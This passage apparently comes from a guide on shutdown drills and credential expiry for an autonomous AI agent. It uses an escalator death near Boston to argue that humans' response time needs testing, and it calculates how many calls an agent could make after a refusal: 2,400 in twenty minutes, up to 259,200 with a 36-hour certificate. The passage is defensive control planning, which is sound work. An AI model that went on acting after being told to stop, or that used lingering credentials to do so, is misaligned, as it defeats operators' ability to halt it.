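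The people who would have to stop the agent need testing too. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A drill should therefore begin with an alert on an ordinary working day, or at night if the agent runs then, rather than with an administrator already at the keyboard. If somebody takes twenty minutes to respond, the agent in the example makes 2,400 calls before any of the measures begins.

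The operator should repeat the check whenever the agent gets a new credential. If somebody later gives this agent a 36-hour certificate so that it can keep working through outages, it could continue making calls for up to 36 hours after a refusal instead of six, for a total of at most 259,200 calls instead of 43,200.
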